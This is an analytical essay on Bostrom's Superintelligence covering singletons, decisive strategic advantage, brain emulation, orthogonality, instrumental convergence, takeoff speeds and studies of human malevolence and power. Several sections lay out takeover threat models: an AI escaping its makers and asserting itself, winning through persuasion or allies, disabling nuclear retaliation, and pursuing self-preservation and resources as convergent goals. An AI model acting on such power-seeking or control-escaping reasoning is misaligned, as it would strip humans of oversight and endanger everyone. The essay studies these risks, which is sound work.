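# Bostrom on human nature, singletons and the choice between brain-like and wholly artificial superintelligence

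## Singletons and the main ways to build a machine mind

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and much of the book is about how people could give such an intellect goals they can live with. On page 190 he considers a machine that would acquire its values much as a child does. He suspects that exact imitation may not be desirable, because human nature "all too often reveals a proclivity to evil", which would be intolerable in a system poised to gain the upper hand over the whole world. He tentatively suggests that it would be better to aim for motives that differ from the human norm in chosen ways, but leaves open whether anyone could do this.

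### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within reach.

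Many arrangements fit this definition. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that its followers favor one another so reliably that everyone else would benefit from joining, and that the resulting behavior is coordinated enough. Life under a singleton would not have to feel like life under a government. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life as people pursued their own aims.

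All of these can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what seems sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Arms races are the obvious example. Bostrom also includes a race to colonize space that would use up resources nobody owns (the economist Robin Hanson has modeled this), and a scenario in which one state or elite gets a decisive technology and uses it to harm or dispossess the rest of humanity. Finally, competition could select, over many generations, for ways of living that nobody would have chosen, and a singleton could change what the competition rewards.

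Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and a bad one is worse than an ordinary bad government because there are no societies outside it to help correct its failures. When a state ruins its economy today, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign inventions filter in, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers.

The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom treats it as an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend alone is weak support, since it could stop at a handful of great powers. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography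 might make some kinds harder to form. The most important route for this report is that a single party gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough, for instance in artificial intelligence, and uses it to stop anyone else from catching up. Such a singleton might last indefinitely if its security technology could also suppress every internal challenge.

In *Superintelligence* Bostrom calls this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines on page 78 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How much is sufficient depends on the strength of rivals. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until 1949, and Bostrom suggests on page 87 that it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to achieve one. The same small stock of bombs would not give a state that advantage now, because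 several others could retaliate with more. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, adds that dominating the world may require much more power than destroying it.

### From copied brains to invented minds

How closely a machine would resemble a person depends partly on how it is built. Bostrom arranges the approaches by how closely they imitate the brain. The closest is whole brain emulation, which he calls "barefaced plagiarism" of nature. The makers would preserve a particular brain, perhaps by turning its tissue into a kind of glass, then cut it into thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, rebuild the network in three dimensions, and attach to each part a mathematical model of how that type of neuron or synapse behaves. A powerful enough computer would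 then run the resulting model. The makers would need a good understanding of how the small components work, but not a theory of how people think.

Bostrom sets a practical standard for success. An emulation does not have to predict exactly what the original brain would have done on a given occasion. It has to keep enough of the brain's functioning to do intellectual work, and on page 33 he distinguishes three grades:

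- A *high-fidelity* emulation has the full knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the person whose brain it copies.
- A *distorted* emulation can do most of the same intellectual labor, but some of its dispositions are significantly non-human.
- A *generic* emulation is somewhat like an infant. It lacks the adult's memories and skills and can learn most of what a normal human can learn. It might be distorted as well.

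The differences between grades of emulation matter a lot for motives, because only a high-fidelity emulation comes with the values of a known person. Bostrom thinks the first emulations would quite likely be of a lower grade, because things tend to work imperfectly before they work well.

Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. When Bostrom wrote, scientists had known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since the mid-1980s, but nobody had emulated the worm. A wiring diagram leaves out the strength of the connections and whether each one excites or inhibits. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the mapping cost per neuron has since fallen from an estimated 16,500 dollars for the original worm map to roughly 100 dollars in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping, and no method has yet captured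 every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

The journalist 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that researchers have now mapped the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, and the entire central nervous system of a male, but that such maps show how a nervous system is organized, not how it operates. To study how it operates, a team at the Janelia research campus in Virginia connected the wiring to a digital body, linking each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from its brain showed activity similar to that in living flies. Amateurs have also used the male map to create demonstrations, including one in which a fly appears to play the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined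 the code, found that most of the demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

Bostrom thinks a push toward emulation could well produce neuromorphic AI first. By this he means AI that copies some of the brain's working principles or parts without reproducing a whole brain. Its makers might combine what they copied with methods of their own. Engineers also use "neuromorphic" to describe chips whose circuits imitate neurons, often to save power. Neuromorphic AI could run on ordinary processors instead of these chips, which could also run programs not based on the organization of the cortex.

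Synthetic AI, whose design engineers work out for themselves, is at the far end. Its border with brain-like AI is blurry, since artificial neural networks began as a loose imitation of nerve cells, and psychological theories of animal learning helped to motivate reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Bostrom allows that a hybrid might reach human-level intelligence first without being recognizably brain-like. He does not claim to know which route would get there first. On pages 28 and 29, he writes that machine intelligence might turn out like flight or like fire. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the first working airplanes did not flap their wings, whereas people first mastered fire by copying fires they found in nature. This comparison is about which approach will work and does not address safety.

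### Architecture, learning and motives

Calling a machine "human-like" can mean that its parts are organized like a brain, that it learns the way people learn, or that it wants what people want. These senses are easy to confuse, and a machine can be human-like in one but not another. A distorted emulation, for example, would have the architecture of a human brain but motives that no human has. Alan Turing proposed a "child machine" that would acquire most of its content by learning. Bostrom points out that this suits neuromorphic and synthetic designs equally, so a machine with an entirely invented architecture could still learn somewhat as a child does.

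However, giving a machine a childhood would not guarantee that it developed a child's values. On page 189, Bostrom gives the example of a newly hatched chick, which becomes attached to whatever suitable moving object it meets on its first day. Experience determines which object that is, but the disposition to become attached is innate. A machine with different dispositions could have the same experiences as a child and acquire different goals. The passage on page 190 is about motives and how a machine would acquire them. Bostrom separately judges that neuromorphic AI is probably less safe than synthetic AI, based largely on how well engineers would understand what they had built.

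Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a machine's intelligence would not determine its motives either. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis holds even if such goals are irrational, or if a fully rational being would see moral truths and act on them, because an agent could fall short of full rationality in that sense and still plan superbly. Bostrom admits some exceptions (a very simple mind may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long). He adds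 in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy.

A generic AI need not feel love, hate or pride, which Bostrom regards as complex adaptations that would take deliberate and expensive effort to recreate. He calls this "at once a big problem and a big opportunity". By default, such an AI would lack ordinary decency, which is the problem, but it would also lack spite and the love of power, which is presumably the opportunity.

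Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the thesis applies to current AI systems, arguing that language models learn from human writing and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. This point about one way of making a mind is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what could exist, not what a given method tends to produce. Heylighen also argues, more ambitiously, that an intelligence without built-in values would have no sense of what is relevant and would be overwhelmed by possibilities, since no physical computer could work out the value of every option. He is surely right that no computer could do this, but people can't either, and they still manage to pursue very narrow ambitions by rough approximation.

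Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do even though final goals can vary widely. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer both need to survive and to have metal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue a useful goal without one. For example, most people find it useful to fill out a tax return but feel no urge to do it.

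Philosophers disagree about whether the usefulness of power would make a machine dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well. He argues that the leading defenses of convergence do not establish the third claim, which the catastrophic predictions require. This is a strong objection to inferring takeover directly from the usefulness of power, but how reassuring it is depends on whether the machine has other concerns that would restrain it, as Thorstad does.

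Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to say precisely how much of the thesis is true. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in a set. He then asks what an agent with randomly drawn final goals would choose if it maximized expected utility. A position that offers every lottery another offers, plus others, can never be worse for such an agent, but many positions cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other nine. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants only one particular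 outcome prefers the boost, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. We therefore can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The difficulty largely disappears at the highest levels of power. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent of this kind, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for machines with a good chance of gaining that much power, unless their prospects without it are already excellent or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a multipolar world, where several powers coexist and even the strongest cannot hope to dominate.

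## How one AI system could come to dominate the world

Bostrom worries about what a machine would want partly because he thinks that one machine could end up able to impose its wishes on everyone else. He argues for this over several chapters of *Superintelligence*, and the argument comes down to four premises. (By "takeoff" he means the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to superintelligence.)

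1. The takeoff could be fast, which for Bostrom means hours, days or weeks.
2. The leading project could be ahead of its nearest rival by more time than the takeoff lasts.
3. It could convert that lead into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. It would then use the advantage to form a singleton.

Bostrom hedges all of this. For instance, he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one lasting many years or decades, but he does not rule out a slow one.

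An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the takeoff matters so much. Suppose a takeoff multiplies a system's capability by a thousand, which is about ten doublings, and the leader starts six months before its only serious rival. If a takeoff lasts four weeks, the leader finishes five months before the rival starts, and for those five months it is a thousand times as capable. If a takeoff lasts ten years, capability doubles once a year, so the leader is never more than about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, an edge that one large company often has over another. If a takeoff lasts one year, the six-month lead amounts to five doublings, or a factor of 32, and it is hard to say whether that would be enough to dominate the world.

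Growth might not be steady, though. On page 82 Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff that is slow for nine months and explosive for the last three. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's explosive growth begins. So a lead can be decisive even if it is shorter than the takeoff, and the second premise is stronger than Bostrom needs.

### How fast a takeoff could be

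In Bostrom's model of a takeoff, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" applied to it (roughly, the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies more than everyone else combined, and each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially.

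Bostrom also considers a case where recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Suppose that outside effort alone doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months until the crossover. Once the system's own growing effort is added, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and in just under 18 months the system has improved a thousandfold. The equation then goes to infinity, which Bostrom does not believe would happen because physical limits would intervene. He offers the example only to show how strong the feedback could be. He expects low recalcitrance because a project could buy or rent more computers, and because a machine that had just learned to read with a ten-year-old's understanding could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

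Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepts the equation but disputes the assumption about recalcitrance. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the same equation gives growth that settles to a constant rate instead of exploding. Benthall then looks at prediction, a skill that any intelligent system needs, and considers four ways to improve it. A system can calculate more accurately, but only up to perfect accuracy. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to pick better starting assumptions, since these are whatever it believed before it saw any data. It can get more informative data, but only by interacting with the outside world.

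Benthall rightly concedes that this is not decisive. We can infer little from a ceiling about the speed of a takeoff unless we know how far below it systems start, and for most real problems, calculating the probabilities exactly takes so much computation that there is a lot of room for improvement. Steady growth can also be fast. A system that went from one to a thousand in a straight line over four weeks would finish five months before a rival that was six months behind had started. Contrary to what Benthall writes, Bostrom also allowed for moderately rising recalcitrance, provided that the effort applied grows fast enough to compensate. The point about data is harder to answer, because an AI that needs the results of an experiment may have to wait for them.

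*Godseed* (Özkural 2014) puts more weight on this kind of delay. Özkural expects experiments and manufacturing to be serious bottlenecks, thinks that only a very large nation could fund such a rapid advance, and thinks the whole globe will most likely take part, as it has with computers so far. He therefore rejects both a "hard" (very fast) takeoff and the idea that a single agent would achieve one. But a takeoff in software might not have to wait for factories. If enough computers already exist to run many copies of the first human-level system, better programs could come first and better hardware later. And even if the whole world contributes to a technology, some project will succeed before the others. Özkural is more confident than his evidence justifies (he rates a hard takeoff as less probable than the theory that extraterrestrials govern the world), but physical bottlenecks are a good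 reason to doubt a takeoff of hours or days.

The rise of large language models is another reason to doubt that one project would gain a decisive advantage. When Bostrom wrote, many people who worried about AI imagined a program that could rewrite its own code and try out the result at once, but language models need long training runs. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale infers that a takeoff would now last months to years and that several projects might go through it together, which makes a decisive advantage less likely. pimpale calls this a slow takeoff, but it would be closer to a moderate one by Bostrom's definitions, and he thinks a moderate takeoff could easily involve either one project or several at the same time.

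### How far ahead the leader would be

Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century, among them the fission bomb, human spaceflight and the intercontinental missile. The first country led the second by very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Most leads of this length would outlast a takeoff of weeks, but none would outlast a takeoff of decades.

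Current gaps in AI are toward the short end of this range. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap varies by subject, and in cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, down from six to ten months in previous tests. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2 similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to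 ten on private ones, which developers cannot practice on.

Most of these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also estimated how long the followers will take to catch up. In July the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was at the level American models had reached about five months before. But on current trends, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would need nearly nine months from the April launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Measuring from release dates can understate a lead, since Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the launch.

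Bostrom's premise is about the leading project's lead over its nearest rival, not one country's lead over another. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. On one popular index, scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on basically the same trajectory, though on Epoch AI's index Anthropic was improving faster. The leader's margin over its closest competitor may therefore be well under five months.

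According to scaling01's estimate, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a five-month lead means being able to complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, which is not enough to take over the world. If progress sped up until a takeoff lasted only weeks, the same lead would be more than enough.

Leads can also grow or shrink. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But followers can copy the leader. Bostrom compares them to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, who lose its shelter if they fall too far back. Followers can also steal the leader's model. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level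 security scale, where level five means withstanding the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model and had the skill to run it could eliminate much of a lead overnight. Theft would help less in a very fast takeoff, because the stolen copy would be out of date almost as soon as it was running.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

An actor can be ahead of its rivals without being able to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that people who want to race for advanced AI seem to imagine a level of capability that beats every lower level, even the one just below it. Progress may be more continuous than this. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. This fits the invented numbers above, where a factor of a thousand looks decisive but a factor of 1.4 does not.

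Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book raised a similar doubt in 2014. By one estimate they discussed, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant noted that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. This participant agreed with Bostrom that very rapid change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such rapid change. Another replied that a team does not have to outproduce everyone if it can defeat a few key armies, or steal faster than the world economy grows. The first answered that governments are more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it steal from them.

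This skepticism seems right about economic growth but is less convincing about weapons, since a small party with the right technology can threaten a much larger one. The hardest obstacle for such a party is nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation, and that leading in a technology that spread gradually through many economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, would not necessarily do this. pimpale lists ways an attacker could overcome the threat. It might kill the leaders who would order the response, find and disable every missile and submarine, shoot down whatever was launched, or simply be willing to suffer the retaliation. The last possibility fits machines rather well, since a digital mind with backup copies in many places could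 lose most of them and keep running.

Recent writers suggest several routes to such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could completely disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and suggest that a state with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. When the 2014 reading group discussed the same example, some members objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and to their many local allies. One replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Violence may not be necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that extraordinary powers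 of persuasion could be enough to win, and Bostrom had imagined a propaganda campaign so effective that other nations voluntarily disarmed.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders who feared a rival's monopoly would act to prevent it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention sabotage and missile strikes on data centers. The usual reply is that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could create a huge lead before anybody acted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that people would be more likely to lose control of AI during such an explosion, in which case no state would have the advantage.

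This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does not address Bostrom's worry, because a system that had escaped control might have the advantage itself. Bostrom says on page 95 that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the power lies more immediately in the system, which might successfully assert itself against its makers.

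### Why people hold back and a machine might not

The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to take over the world, though some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly and let an international agency control nuclear technology. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. In the following decade, President Eisenhower rejected a preventive war, saying, as pimpale quotes him, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

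The US nuclear monopoly may not have been decisive. One member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. But Bostrom thinks humans have more general reasons for restraint, which might not apply to an AI.

People dislike large gambles. Most would not stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Neither bet loses anything on average, but people refuse because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. For a machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, the last ton of metal might be as useful to it as the first. If so, it would take either bet as soon as the odds were slightly better than fair.

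People also follow rules, play social roles, and often settle for a good enough outcome. They know that revolutions tend to disappoint revolutionaries. A superintelligence might have no such rules, and it might foresee the results of its actions more clearly.

Conspirators also risk being betrayed by one another. Suppose that sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty. Nothing then stops thirty-five of the sixty from shutting out the other twenty-five, or twenty of the thirty-five from shutting out the other fifteen, so each of the original hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A unified AI would not have this problem. Finally, conquest is expensive and horrible, but it would be less so for a power that could disarm everyone at the press of a button without hurting anybody.

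Bostrom claims that these restraints need not hold back an AI, but some of them still could. An AI might not use its advantage if it had modest goals or if it cared about other things, as Thorstad does when he declines to rob a bank.

A different objection is that no agent could keep a singleton together. In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine, argues that a ruler who transforms the world also undermines the assumptions its own values rest on. Any system that large would need specialized parts, and without an outside enemy the parts would compete until they destroyed its unity and values. Tivy adds that researchers spent about twenty years looking for a mathematical design that would provably avoid this, and failed. He connects the failure to results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

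These theorems rule out certain kinds of proof, but they do not show that a system would drift. A machine could be very stable without being able to prove it. Most of Tivy's other evidence comes from human minds and human states, which cannot restore themselves from a backup. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Bostrom quotes, suggests staffing a government with copies of one carefully checked emulation and replacing each copy after a short period of work, before its outlook can change. This would not help if the checked values no longer made sense in a transformed world, which is the stronger part of Tivy's argument. But even if he is right, a singleton that eventually fell apart could still do what it liked for a century before then, and Tivy himself expects human extinction if artificial general intelligence works.

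### Why a world of many powers might not last

Bostrom thinks that even if several powers emerged from the takeoff with none dominant, one could still come to dominate later. A second breakthrough might make this possible, for example if emulated human researchers invented an AI that could improve itself. Suppose two projects emerge from the first takeoff three days apart, and their machines do research a thousand times faster than people. Three days would then be equivalent to about eight years of human research, so a gap that made no difference in the first takeoff could be decisive in the second. The leader would lose this added advantage if secrets also leaked a thousand times faster.

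Size could also become more of an advantage. Large organizations waste a lot of effort on supervision, office politics and employees whose goals differ from their employer's. An organization of digital workers who all had the same final goal would avoid much of this, and could grow far larger than a firm or state can now. A government could use equally loyal police and soldiers.

Or the powers might agree to unite, since they would all gain by avoiding wars and arms races. Catching cheats could be difficult even with reliable lie detectors, because an official could order a violation and then erase her memory of it. The powers would also have to divide the gains. A machine that could bind itself irrevocably might announce that it will reject any deal giving it less than 99 percent, unless the others had already bound themselves to refuse such demands. Bostrom sees no clear reason why this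 would delay an agreement for long, if the parties could reach one at all. But to enforce it on matters of survival, they would need an agency stronger than any of them, and that agency would in effect be a singleton. If they failed to agree, they might fight, and either one side would win or the conflict would never end.

Bostrom thinks lasting competition would also be unsafe, because it might favor minds that did nothing but work, had no use for music or friendship, and perhaps lacked consciousness.

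### The weaker premise

Bostrom's doubts about giving a machine human motives require only that some AI system might be in a position to form a singleton, not that a singleton is likely. A system could reach that position through a fast takeoff, a moderate one that sped up near the end, or a later breakthrough in a world of several powers. Whether it would then form a singleton depends on its goals. The premise that a system might reach this position would be false if bottlenecks, theft and sabotage were sure to keep every system within reach of its rivals. The present gaps of a few months are some evidence that rivals can keep up at the current speed, but much weaker evidence that they could do so if AI began to improve itself many times faster.

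## Why human nature might disqualify a human-like system

Bostrom's remark about evil comes in a chapter on value loading, the problem of giving an AI the intended values as its final goals. Programmers who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in code, down to mathematical operators, and Bostrom thinks this is probably hopeless for any plausible human value. Yet children acquire complicated values without anyone writing them down. In Bostrom's simplified account, we start life with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and with inborn dispositions to acquire more. Our genes contain no concept of a person or of well-being, but they build a brain that forms both concepts over several years. Some inborn mechanism then makes us care about people's well-being but not about flowerpots, which we also learn to recognize. Bostrom calls this process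 associative value accretion.

He thinks that engineers would find it very hard to copy. Evolution took ages to produce the mechanism, which presumably works only in something built like a human brain, and anyone who had a faithful enough emulation could skip childhood and start with an adult. Only after this does he add that exact imitation "may not even be desirable". So the remark about evil is a second reason for a conclusion he had already reached, and he gives it in half a sentence. Written out in full, the argument seems to be this:

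1. Human nature often reveals a proclivity to evil. (Bostrom states this but offers no evidence.)
2. A machine with exactly human dispositions would share the proclivity. (He leaves this for the reader to supply.)
3. Society can live with the proclivity in one person among many, because other people can resist him, punish him or wait for him to die. (The reader has to supply this too.)
4. Nobody could do the same to a system with a decisive strategic advantage. (This follows more or less from the meaning of the term.)
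5. The proclivity would therefore be intolerable in any system poised to gain such an advantage. (Bostrom states this.)
6. So it may be undesirable to give an AI exactly human dispositions. (Bostrom states this, with the "may".)

Bostrom's conclusion is modest. A machine could depart from the human norm in a few respects and keep to it in all the others. He also doesn't claim here that human dispositions are worse than any particular alternative. If every alternative were worse, people might have to accept a human-like system even if it were intolerable.

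If by a proclivity to evil Bostrom means that some people are dangerous, the makers could copy somebody else. If he means that nearly anyone would do evil under the wrong conditions, choosing a better person might not help. Research on personality is relevant to how many people are dangerous to begin with, and research on power is relevant to how the rest might change if they gained it.

### How common dangerous people are

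Psychologists who study malevolence often look at four overlapping traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people for gain), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt, often with impulsiveness) and sadism. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that Hitler, Mao and Stalin had high levels of such traits. Stalin, for instance, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, some of them former friends. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may notice malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain much of what happened.

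People have these traits to different degrees, so any count of dangerous people depends on where one draws the line. *What is malevolence?*, an online essay, cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults, that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 percent. The figure was 1.2 percent on a test that gives a lot of weight to criminal behavior, and 12.9 percent among managers, executives and certain other professionals. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder also depend on the criteria. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 percent had it if only one of their symptoms had to cause trouble in their lives, and 1 percent if all of them had to.

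Some questionnaire answers are more alarming. Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries completed a short survey of the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked received two, and 12 percent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

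This does not mean that one person in six is a sadist. It is easy to agree with a sentence, and someone who agrees with the one about hell may be thinking of a murderer or a person they resent. But people with these traits also have reasons to hide them. Read cautiously, the results suggest that at least a few percent of people have traits that would be frightening in an absolute ruler. Most people do not, but those who seek power might be more likely to have them.

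People with no taste for cruelty can also do terrible things because they think they are right. Althaus has since written that Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism shared features including moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The same person can have both conviction and dark traits. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism, and that Hitler avoided meat on moral grounds. A machine that acquired values as people do might also acquire such conviction, and a test for cruelty would not detect it.

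### What power does to the rest

Powerful people may behave badly because power has changed them, or because ruthless people are better at getting it. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to assign power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with 478 Swiss business students, making 162 of them leaders. Each leader divided real money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. With one follower, the leader could keep a default split of 220 points to 190, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180 in total.

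Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of choosing to do harm. The chance rose to 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

A second experiment, with 168 leaders, ran for fifteen rounds. Before assigning roles, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 percent chose the harmful option. Some leaders received more followers after five rounds and the fourth option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. Leaders who had scored higher for honesty on a personality test weeks earlier did harm less often at the start, but they too got worse as their power grew.

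The extra power came with other changes. In the second experiment, a single follower lost 60 points when the leader took 50, whereas three followers lost only 20 each. The fourth option also tripled the leader's reward. Leaders may therefore have done more harm because each victim lost less or because the reward was bigger, rather than because power had changed their character. This matters less for Bostrom's argument, because a system about to take over the world would also face an enormous reward and could spread the harm over billions of people.

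Not everyone in these experiments gave in. Bendahan and colleagues found that added power had a greater effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018), who cites this result, suggests that power may corrupt such people by making them more narcissistic. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reports that Mead's study linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. If the effect depends on a hormone, it's unclear whether it would carry over to a machine. A detailed emulation might reproduce the hormone's influence on the brain, while a looser imitation of human learning might leave it out.

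Many other psychologists have studied power without giving anybody any. They "prime" people, for example by asking them to recall an occasion when they were in charge, and this research has held up badly:

- *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies. In the first two, the primes failed to change even how powerful people felt, let alone how much they cared about their reputations.
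- Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tried to reproduce a finding that feeling powerful makes people better at golf, and concluded that power may have little or no effect.
- FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat that study of power, which failed.
- Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, reviewed 70 close replications from the wider field of social priming. The effect was smaller than the original in 94 percent of them, and only 17 percent found a significant effect in the original direction.

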